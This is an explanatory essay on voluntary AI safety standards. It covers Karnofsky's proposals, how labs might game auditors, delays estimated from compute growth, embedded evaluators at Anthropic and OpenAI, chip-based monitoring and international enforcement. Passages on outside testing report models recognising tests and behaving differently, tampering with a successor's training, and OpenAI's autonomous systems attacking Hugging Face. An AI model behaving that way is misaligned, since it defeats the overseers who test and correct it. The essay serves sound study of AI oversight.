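Karnofsky described several loopholes in his own example. A lab could choose a lenient auditor, or follow the wording of the ban while violating its spirit. It could also abandon the standard and only have to disclose the decision. He largely agreed with critics who called any plausible standard "squishy" or gameable, but he thought that even such a standard could change behavior a lot.

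Karnofsky argued that a lab would find it harder to release a risky model if it had already promised to meet a standard. To get around the standard, somebody at the lab would have to pick a lenient auditor, and colleagues who disapproved might complain, resign or talk to a journalist. If the lab falsely claimed to comply, a whistleblower might expose it, and Karnofsky noted that such claims in other industries could amount to consumer or securities fraud. He also thought it would help to agree in advance that certain evidence of safety was not good enough, even if a lot remained open to judgment. A lab could still release a dangerous model, but the added difficulty might make it prefer to do its best with a less capable one while investing in alignment.

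Karnofsky did not want companies' promises to be strictly binding, because he thought nobody could predict the future well enough to write good binding ones. In 2026 he said the promises work through embarrassment, since a company that has publicly linked a protection with safe AI will work hard to avoid falling short of it. He believed this had happened at Anthropic, and he credited the company's policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

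Embarrassment only works when outsiders can see what the lab has done. They can see it release a model it had promised to hold back, but a larger internal training run or a half-hearted test is much easier to hide. The example standard is therefore likely to restrain deployment better than scaling, unless someone inside the lab speaks up.

A lenient auditor is even harder to expose, because nobody has to lie. The example standard uses words like "seems", "significant" and "strong", and a sympathetic auditor can interpret each one in the lab's favor. Barnes acknowledged this problem in her own tests, where a human sometimes had to play the victim of a scam or decide whether the model had completed a task. She worried that the result could depend on whether the auditor liked the lab. She wanted written procedures that left the auditor little discretion, though she expected some trust would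 always be necessary.

Well-meaning people can also game a standard. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that staff who have to carry out a safety measure they find unreasonable may put their effort into meeting "its letter rather than its spirit". A severe penalty for failing a test can also distort the test. He said he had felt enormous pressure at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the most dangerous abilities, because its policy would otherwise have required it to pause or slow down alone. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he worked there and had argued for removing the requirement. His account is still direct evidence that a ban like the one in the Playbook gives a lab a motive to find its own models harmless.

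Karnofsky now says it was never a good goal to design policies that would improve a company where nobody valued safety, and that safety policies depend mostly on some people in the company taking them seriously. This claim is more modest than the one in the Playbook, where bad publicity and the prospect of regulation were supposed to influence labs whatever their motives. It is also easier to believe, because a vague standard can help a safety-minded employee win an argument but probably does little in a company without such employees.

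Paul Christiano was much more optimistic about policies stricter than Karnofsky's example. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that a very good policy, implemented effectively, could reduce risk perhaps tenfold. He thought clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that labs could then manage the danger or pause. His main worry was whether labs would adopt good policies and carry them out. A commenter called the tenfold figure "wild" and argued that a lot depends on how difficult the underlying problem is.

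### Would careless labs overtake careful ones?

Even if every signatory does what it promised, the standard may backfire if it slows down careful labs and lets careless ones pass them. Karnofsky called this "a serious risk". He was counting partly on careless labs having trouble finding staff and customers, and partly on regulation that would eventually apply to everyone.

In the interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky suggested writing an exception into the standard. A lab could go ahead with a dangerous system if it showed either that the system was safe or that someone else was about to do the same. Wiblin objected that the craziest developers could then lead everyone else "down the garden path". Karnofsky asked what the alternative was. He found it hard to see how the standard could do harm if a lab had to wait until a rival had caught up, though the world would still be frightening. If a lab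 could go ahead as soon as a rival came close, he thought the standard might speed things up a little, but the careful labs would not fall behind.

METR's September 2023 proposal included a stricter exception. A lab could continue if it believed the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. METR hoped a lab would take protective measures seriously to avoid having to make this announcement.

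Karnofsky later thought that this overestimated both the tests and the politicians. A lab may be unable for a long time to show either that the risk from its models is low or that it is high. He expected that if the lab declared an emergency during that time, nobody would act. He also wrote that getting responsible developers to slow down alone had never been part of his idea. The example in the Playbook doesn't make this clear, because it has no exception for competition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing if its protections fell behind. In February 2026, the company gave up its promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. It cited competition, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

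An exception of this kind keeps careful labs from falling behind by letting them continue despite the danger. A lab will pause only for as long as its lead lasts. A careful lab can do a great deal under such a standard if it is two years ahead, but almost nothing if it is two weeks ahead. A longer pause would require someone to slow down the rival. METR expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly describes self-regulation as an important first step that needs government intervention to ensure compliance.

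### How much time could a standard buy?

Carl Shulman assumes that effective compute grows at least fourfold each year, and this rate can be used to estimate how long a holdout would need to catch up. Effective compute is a developer's computing power, adjusted for improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same hardware.

Suppose the careful labs stop at the point where their systems become dangerous, and a holdout has one-sixteenth of their effective compute. After a year it has a quarter, and after two years it has caught up. If its resources are smaller by a factor of k, it needs t years, where 4^t = k. Therefore:

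t = log k / log 4

The same formula gives the delay if the standard itself cuts the holdout's resources by a factor of k, for example because investors and engineers stay away. If the holdout has one-sixteenth of the resources, a one-year delay, the lower end of Shulman's range, corresponds to sixteenfold growth a year.

| Factor by which the holdout's resources are smaller (k) | Delay if effective compute grows fourfold a year | Delay if it grows sixteenfold a year |
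|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 16 | 2 years | 1 year |
| 64 | 3 years | 18 months |

At fourfold annual growth, each further halving of the holdout's resources delays it by only another six months. Cutting them by a factor of 64 instead of 2 would be an enormous achievement for a voluntary standard, but it would add just two and a half years. In Shulman's words, "exponential regulatory decay only buys linear delay". For a technology that grew by 5% a year, halving a holdout's resources would set it back about 14 years, which helps explain why campaigns against nuclear power could have such lasting effects.

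The formula also applies to Karnofsky's hope that careless labs would have trouble finding staff and customers. If this trouble halved a careless lab's effective compute, the lab would be delayed by six months, which is useful but much less than the hope might suggest. If the lab began level with the leaders and lost nothing by refusing to sign, the delay would be zero.

One of his suggested exceptions was generous. He said a standard could let a lab deploy a dangerous system once a rival came within an order of magnitude of it. If this means a tenth of the effective compute, a rival whose compute grows fourfold a year would still be about 20 months behind. A leader with a shorter lead than that would not have to wait. In his nearcast, Magma's lead was between six months and two years.

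These figures assume that the holdout's growth rate stays the same. It might fall if the holdout had been copying the leaders' algorithms and they stopped publishing new ones. Governments could also try to limit growth directly, which Christiano mentioned as an option in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. Suppose a dangerous system needs 64 times as much effective compute as the holdout has now. The holdout would reach that level in three years if its compute grew fourfold a year, and in six years if a limit held it to twofold. A limit on growth adds more delay the further away the danger is, whereas a one-off cut adds the same delay whenever it happens. But a holdout that has refused a voluntary standard won't accept a limit on its growth unless someone enforces it.

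The value of a few months' delay depends largely on what people can do with it. Shulman's hope that researchers might solve alignment in the extra months is most plausible late in the process, when they can study models that are nearly dangerous and perhaps use safe ones to speed up their work. During a delay in 2023, they would have had only much weaker models to study. Shulman added that doing something sensible before the last few months or years would be far more to civilization's credit.

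A delay also helps a lab more if the lab has prepared for it, because good security can take years to build. Six months might be enough for Magma to meet the standard's security requirement if it had started years earlier, but would be far too short if it started only after its model had failed the test.

A delay can also have a downside. Karnofsky acknowledged the argument that if transformative AI arrives later, the world will have more computing power to run it on, so everything may then happen faster. He still thought slower was better on balance, because so much of the work on alignment, security and standards had barely begun. The case for a short delay is weakest if the careful labs just wait while others add hardware, because the careful labs may then face the same problem with a smaller lead and less time to react.

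## Who was meant to do the monitoring, and of what?

Karnofsky used "monitoring" for two tasks. One is to check whether a lab that has accepted a standard is keeping to it. The other is to find dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world, including those whose developers have not accepted any standard and may be hiding. Checking a willing lab takes an auditor whom the lab lets in and outsiders can trust. Finding a hidden project is closer to espionage and arms control, because someone has to discover the project before anyone can inspect it, and then has to be able to stop it.

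By December 2026, outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed to let four organizations in. The worldwide search was still mostly at the proposal stage.

### From testing models to watching labs

Outside testing began with models that were nearly ready for release. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these groups tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

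Testing only the finished model is enough for a standard that only restricts releases, if the tests are good. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why such testing isn't enough to judge a lab's safety. A misaligned model may do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model can't judge those. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, pointed to an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests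 of the final model could not have caught it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an intermediate step, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. METR used this access to assess the risk from misaligned AI agents inside the companies over a one-month window.

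In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. The evaluators would verify that the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside the bank's staff, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for its competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

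Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access. Its six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see this material on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

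A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a limited assignment: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice |
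| Goodfire | Looks inside models to help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Looks for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error; a test of OpenAI's monitoring systems may follow |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |

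### What the evaluators can see

Several safety researchers thought OpenAI had promised more than this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

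*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to hold them, but thought they fell well short of Altman's pledge.

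The rule about employees matters for Karnofsky's idea of a standard because he relied partly on insiders to expose a lab that cheated. An employee who thinks a safety test was half-hearted is less likely to describe it to an assessor if the company will hear about the conversation first.

### Who may redact or delay a report?

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain non-public information but can't veto publication of METR's findings. METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier, more restrictive agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although the company redacted nothing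 and they did not change their conclusions.

OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask its assessors to delay publication, on terms that differ between assessors. Apollo said that OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and that Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell the public if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

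Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. This restriction would be a problem under Karnofsky's example standard, because any model that OpenAI had to hold back would be an internal one. Transluce could tell the committee about that model, but not the public or rival labs that had agreed to hold back on the understanding that OpenAI would do the same.

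METR's first major report under the new arrangement with Anthropic shows how much a company can remove without a veto. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

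This is a respectable reason, since a report that helped careless labs go faster would defeat the purpose of monitoring. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, though other experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold. A standard depends on such judgments, and an outsider who can publicly reach a different conclusion offsets some of the pressure that Karnofsky felt inside Anthropic to reach the convenient one.

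### Who pays, and who can send the evaluators home?

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is also paying one of its own evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and that there is no settled system for funding it.

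Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI provides only computing power, equipment and workspace, but it must approve the staff Transluce sends. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked a lot like contract work. Philanthropic grants are another way to pay evaluators.

Monitors can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

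People at METR have argued that labs' reluctance to share information limited their work more than a shortage of staff did, so embedding evaluators may remove the larger obstacle. The point about revocable access is harder to answer, because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's main protection is that a company would look bad if it removed its evaluators, which is the same kind of pressure that is supposed to make labs keep their voluntary standards.

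### Abilities that are harder to measure

Even a fully independent evaluator with complete access needs tests that work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

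At that rate, task lengths grow about tenfold in a year. A test built around 27-hour tasks would then need tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and evaluators would have to find skilled people willing to attempt them for comparison. That comparison also becomes less useful as models overtake people. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models already usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested.

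The speed of AI progress is also a problem for audits that take months. If the trend continued, time horizons would slightly more than double during Apollo's four months at OpenAI, so a final report could describe models that the lab had already replaced. Ongoing access helps, but only if evaluators can publish findings during the audit.

Barnes hoped in 2023 that better tests would make labs more willing to sign standards, and later contributed to METR's 2026 update. If the tests can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, an auditor will either stop both or let both through, depending on how cautious the auditor is.

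### IAIA, the imaginary agency

In his 2022 nearcast, Karnofsky assigned worldwide monitoring to a hypothetical organization called IAIA, for International AI Agency. He modeled the name on the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. IAIA would track projects that might produce transformative AI, and act to censure or shut down the dangerous ones.

Karnofsky left open whether IAIA would be a private nonprofit, an agency backed by a treaty, or something in between. As a nonprofit, it could monitor only companies that gave it permission and help, which would make it much like METR.

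He mostly imagined an agency that worked by persuasion. IAIA would attract the best experts, and its recommendations would be so well argued that governments would normally follow them. He called this "informal legitimacy". Governments could make the advice easier to act on. For example, Congress could authorize the executive branch in advance to follow IAIA's formal recommendations. Large providers of computing power could also give preference to developers that IAIA endorsed.

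Unlike an AI safety standard, IAIA would not be bound to a formal scheme that required a particular response to a particular event. This discretion would let it respond to dangers that nobody foresaw. But labs would find it harder to predict what the agency would do, and a government that disliked a recommendation could more easily ignore it.

In the scenario, until someone has AI that is both transformative and safe, IAIA monitors projects, encourages good safety practices and helps developers share useful information. It has to be selective about what it shares, because a discovery about how models become misaligned may also reveal how to make them more powerful. IAIA might share such a discovery with cautious labs and keep it from others. Karnofsky didn't settle how the agency would decide which labs were cautious enough. METR now has a smaller version of the same problem, because it knows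 things about Anthropic that could help Anthropic's competitors.

Once safe and powerful systems exist, IAIA and the careful lab Magma use them to reduce the danger from everyone else's systems and try to prevent misuse. Karnofsky hoped that because these systems seemed safe, people would adopt them widely and put a lot of resources into them, which would help careful developers stay ahead of dangerous projects.

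If this succeeds, misaligned AI will no longer be the main worry, but people or governments might still use advanced technology to seize power from others. Karnofsky wanted AI developers at that point to help people become more capable and more concerned with the good of everyone. He said much less about how an agency would do this than about how it would monitor the labs.

One reader had little hope that the world could run competent global monitoring, or even sort out antitrust rules so that AI companies could cooperate. The reader hoped that prediction markets, better voting systems and other new institutions might help governments make wiser decisions. Karnofsky thought this work was worthwhile, but said the reforms might take too long and their effects were hard to predict. He preferred to work out which specific measures would reduce the risk, and then what institutions those measures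 needed.

### Chips that report their use

IAIA also needs a way to detect undeclared projects. Karnofsky speculated that the chips most important for AI could have features that let others monitor how much the chips were being used, or even shut them down. Countries or companies could agree to give one another access to these features. He compared this with the Treaty on Open Skies, under which members let one another fly unarmed observation planes over their territory. The United States and Russia had both left that treaty by the time he wrote.

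Chips are attractive to monitor because training a frontier model takes a great many of them and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Running that many chips also takes a large building and a lot of electricity, whereas an algorithm can be sent by email.

Thousands of busy chips may be training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, and a report that they are busy doesn't show which. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more informative system in which chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs, and inspectors would check whether the records could account for the snapshots. Inspectors would also track who owned the chips, so that nobody could quietly collect enough of them outside the system.

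Monitoring that relies on new chip features could verify that a declared training run followed the agreed rules. Someone would still have to test whether the resulting model was dangerous, and would run into the measurement problems that METR describes. Chips without those features would also remain in use for years.

Better algorithms gradually weaken this kind of monitoring too. Suppose they cut the number of chips needed for a dangerous system by two-thirds each year. A project that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years and about 1,100 in four. An agency that could easily spot a project using 90,000 chips might miss one using 1,100. Running a stolen model takes far less hardware than training it, so an agency that watched only for large training runs would probably also miss a thief.

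### Could the United States enforce a standard abroad by itself?

Karnofsky thought enforcement abroad could begin without every country's consent. The United States already looks for signs that other states are developing nuclear weapons, without asking permission, and may respond with anything from threats of sanctions to cyberattacks or military strikes. He suggested it could treat AI projects similarly if they used huge amounts of computing power and had not volunteered information about whether they met the standards.

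In the worst case, IAIA might urge governments to suppress dangerous AI development around the world "by any means necessary". Karnofsky thought this could become one of the main remaining hopes if somebody was about to deploy a catastrophic system. Governments might then have to act on limited information. He also worried that a government might respond to the warning by deciding to deploy the most advanced AI it could before its rivals did.

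The United States has some leverage that doesn't depend on a treaty. In October 2022 it began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it could allow sales of such chips only to buyers who let inspectors see how they use them. This would work best on developers who have no other supplier, though it would also encourage them and their governments to find one.

The nuclear precedent gives less support to acting alone than it may seem to. Most countries have accepted the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and IAEA inspectors work under related agreements. When the United States puts pressure on suspected violators, it often relies on a rule that those countries have accepted and on evidence that inspectors have collected. Karnofsky also cites chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, as a technology that governments have suppressed. Governments did this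 through a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which also restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

Force without inspection has a mixed record. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq then pursued enrichment in secret, and inspectors discovered the extent of its program only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, but they found no stockpiles. Nuclear inspectors in the country had reported shortly before the invasion that they had no evidence of a revived weapons program, and on this question they were more accurate than the governments that overruled them.

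AI would probably be harder to judge from a distance than uranium enrichment, which takes distinctive equipment and leaves traces that inspectors can find with swabs. A large data center has many lawful uses, and the same machines can train a dangerous model one month and serve customers the next. A government that acted on satellite pictures and electricity bills might attack a harmless project or leave a dangerous one alone.

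The most important difference may be which country is the target. Sanctions and threats have sometimes restrained weaker states, though they did not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. The United States did not stop the Soviet Union or China from building nuclear weapons. If the dangerous AI project belonged to a nuclear power, trying to end it by force could start a catastrophic war.

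Karnofsky's claim therefore seems most plausible for small and medium-sized developers that depend on American chips or cloud services. For a large rival, some form of agreement looks necessary. The United States would also struggle to demand that others follow a standard it did not enforce on its own companies.

### The British alternative

Britain has proposed to start with an agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree on a "Manchester Compact". According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026),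 the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

Burnham had just received a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He read out its warning that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was accelerating development (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The institute also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

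The compact would mostly help with checking labs that governments already know about. If G20 members required independent checks, a company could no longer decide whether to let evaluators in, which would partly answer Gyges's objection to METR's role. The compact would do less to find a secret project, since a promise to report incidents wouldn't expose a developer who is hiding or a government that is helping to hide one.

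The compact could still make later enforcement easier. A country that has publicly accepted independent checks has to explain why it refuses them, and other governments can cite a shared rule when they respond. But Britain first has to persuade the United States and China to accept the same principles, which is likely to be harder the more they would have to reveal about their own AI projects.

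## What did the funder try to learn from standards in other industries?

In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, Karnofsky (2023) offered on 26 May 2023 to pay people to study how other industries had solved the problems they met in developing standards. He wanted people to study many precedents, including nuclear inspection, before they wrote rules for AI. He thought it was very hard to design a standard from first principles, because other industries had run into problems that a newcomer wouldn't foresee and had sometimes taken decades to solve them. Standards usually take a very long time to gain wide adoption, and he hoped to "speedrun" the process in case transformative AI arrived soon.

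Two Washington research groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security, had already held workshops in the fall of 2022 on how several industries developed standards. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) drew lessons from these workshops and warned that AI would be a harder case, because people didn't agree on what counted as AI and its possible uses were multiplying.

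### The call for case studies

When Karnofsky wrote the call, people interested in AI standards disagreed about whether industry associations or independent nonprofits should draft the rules, and how costly a standard could become before companies refused to adopt it. They also disagreed about whether outsiders should check a company's claim that its model lacked a dangerous ability, and who could do this while staying neutral and understanding the company well enough. Karnofsky also wanted to know how often voluntary rules had shaped later law.

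He gave all the writers the same list of questions, including how much access auditors got, what happened to a company that stopped complying, and whether the standard had prevented harm or only came after it.

The International Organization for Standardization alone maintains almost 25,000 standards, so Karnofsky had to choose which kinds to study. Many standards ensure quality or make products compatible, and companies have commercial reasons to follow them. He was more interested in rules that companies adopt to show social responsibility, especially voluntary ones that had influenced regulation. He also looked for cases that resembled AI in other ways.

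| What he looked for | Why it was relevant to AI | Examples he suggested |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Standards for dangerous activities tend to be more demanding | Nuclear safety, biosafety, airlines, drugs |
| Difficult or even adversarial audits | It can take knowledge and creativity to find out what an AI system is able to do | Financial regulation, some labor standards |
| Graded conditions | Strong signs of danger may call for more protection than weak ones | Ratings of large financial institutions |
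| Failures as well as successes | A trusted check can give false confidence | Credit ratings |

By default, the project would pay for up to 50 hours of work per study at $75 an hour or more, so a 50-hour study would cost at least $3,750. Karnofsky chose which proposals to recommend, and Open Philanthropy provided the money. Writers didn't have to be experts in the industry. They could do their research by reading and interviewing people. Karnofsky also suggested that they try language models, though he preferred that they cite more reliable sources.

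Karnofsky had read in one model's answer that standards such as BSL-4, the strictest level of biosafety, originated with the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. He could find no source for this, and an expert was fairly sure it was false. A reader called Naevia then found that the conference had recommended four levels of containment much like today's and had heavily influenced later American guidelines. Karnofsky had also heard that some regulators worked inside financial companies every day. He decided this was probably wrong, but American regulators do keep resident examiners at the largest banks.

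The common questions should make the studies easier to compare, and the request for failures reduces the risk of collecting only success stories. But Karnofsky was mainly looking at standards that companies had widely adopted, so the studies provide little evidence about how often nobody adopts a new standard. Fifty hours is also enough time to describe an audit but rarely enough to establish whether it prevents accidents, so writers have to rely on existing evaluations for that.

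### What Karnofsky learned from farm animal welfare

Karnofsky had done one small study himself. It was based on a conversation with Lewis Bollard, who led Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals.

Bollard described several competing welfare standards. Some mostly describe what the industry already does, and almost every company follows them. Independent nonprofits run stricter ones, which fewer companies follow. The people who revise a standard probably try to keep participation at about the same level, so they can't raise the requirements much. Karnofsky inferred that a standard's first draft could have a lasting effect on how strict it is, although anyone dissatisfied can still start a competing standard.

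Bollard also thought that activists had been important in persuading many companies to accept higher welfare standards over the previous decade. These activists included people who protested and took no part in writing the rules. He suggested meeting companies before a draft was far along, so that they felt included and could raise their concerns. Karnofsky passed this on to people working on AI standards.

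Karnofsky also took from the conversation the argument that, even without formal audits, companies that falsely claim to comply risk exposure and a fraud case. He used this argument in the Playbook a few weeks later.

This pressure probably works better on farms than on AI labs. An undercover worker with a camera can show that hens are in cages, and anyone who sees the film will understand it. A worker at a lab might see a test that seems too easy, but only an expert could judge whether it was inadequate, and other experts might disagree. Fraud law also punishes false statements, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by making vague promises. Karnofsky recognized part of this problem in the call, when he gave farm animal welfare as an example of a standard that seems easy to verify and said he couldn't count on AI being like that.

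### Forty studies and no synthesis

The call produced "several dozen" studies, which Karnofsky said he found informative and helpful. On 20 June 2024, he published a list of those he had permission to share, *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 2024). He had hoped to read them all and write up his reflections, but this took so long that he released the links on their own. He does not seem to have published a synthesis since.

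The public list has 40 entries, on subjects including drug development, credit card security, doping in boxing and the precautions against moon germs during Apollo 11. Moritz von Knebel wrote six of them. Karnofsky had said he would try to avoid duplicates, but the list includes two studies of the US aviation regulator and two of international banking rules. No entry is devoted to credit ratings, which he had singled out as a failure.

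Forty studies at $3,750 each would have cost $150,000. The actual total may have been lower, since some writers worked for free or adapted earlier work, or higher, since the hourly rate could exceed $75. Either way, the project was cheap for a funder of Open Philanthropy's size, and a synthesis would have added little to the cost. The call had even included an invitation to look for patterns across many standards.

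One entry on the list, by Morgan Simpson and Robert Trager, compares aviation and nuclear power. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, from Oxford, also draws eight lessons from those two industries and uses them to advise groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Without an overall account from Karnofsky, it is hard to tell which studies changed his mind.

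### Iraq met its inspection goals

One study on the list, von Knebel's *Case Study*, describes how the IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its more than 800 inspectors compare a facility's records with what the government has reported, then check that the material is there. They also put seals on containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work.

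Before 1991, the agency judged its work by how fully it met its inspection goals. In Iraq it met 100% of them while the government was running a secret weapons program. The inspections covered the facilities Iraq had declared, which had no obvious link to the secret program. After Iraq, the agency had to check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct.

Von Knebel compares Iraq to an AI system that scores well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure. An AI lab is a closer parallel. An auditor might correctly find that a model passes every agreed test, while the danger comes from another model that the lab never submitted or from a use that nobody thought to test.

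The history of the International Atomic Energy Agency offers some evidence that voluntary rules can become law. The agency first applied safeguards in 1959, to a uranium sale from Canada to Japan, and more countries asked for them during the 1960s. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Governments found it easier to agree on the treaty's content and how to verify compliance because a working inspection system already existed.

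Enforcement remained weak. Governments have never agreed on a definition of noncompliance, and the agency's board of member states decides each case. The board can suspend assistance to a country, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The board reported Romania and Libya to the council "for information purposes only", and the council did nothing. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009.

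Von Knebel concludes that a weak first version does little lasting harm, because the agency later strengthened its rules. This seems to contradict what Karnofsky had learned about standards for farm animals, where the first draft tended to fix the level of ambition. Both can be true if a standard mostly stays where it started until a failure embarrasses everyone involved. The agency's largest reforms followed the discovery in Iraq, and even then it did not approve the Additional Protocol until 1997. The protocol gives inspectors wider access, but countries may still decline it. The agency also began to assess countries as a whole, starting with Australia in 2001, and in 2012 several member states questioned this approach.

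Such a history suggests that people should not give up on a standard just because its first version is poor. But an AI lab standard that improves only after a serious failure may improve too late, and six years is a long time in AI development.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

A second study, von Knebel's *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, covers a case closer to what Karnofsky had in mind, because the companies wrote their own rules. Responsible Care, a chemical industry program, began in Canada in the 1980s and spread to the United States later that decade. The share of people with a favorable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%, and a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands in 1984. Companies wanted to regain the public's trust and avoid stricter laws. They found that people living far from a plant judged its owner by the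 reputation of the whole industry, so careful companies suffered for the behavior of others.

The American trade association made the code a condition of membership but at first did little to check compliance. Companies rated themselves each year on a six-point scale, from taking no action to reassessing existing practices. The association had not expelled any members for breaking the rules by the early 2000s, when it introduced compulsory outside audits. Companies could choose their own auditors.

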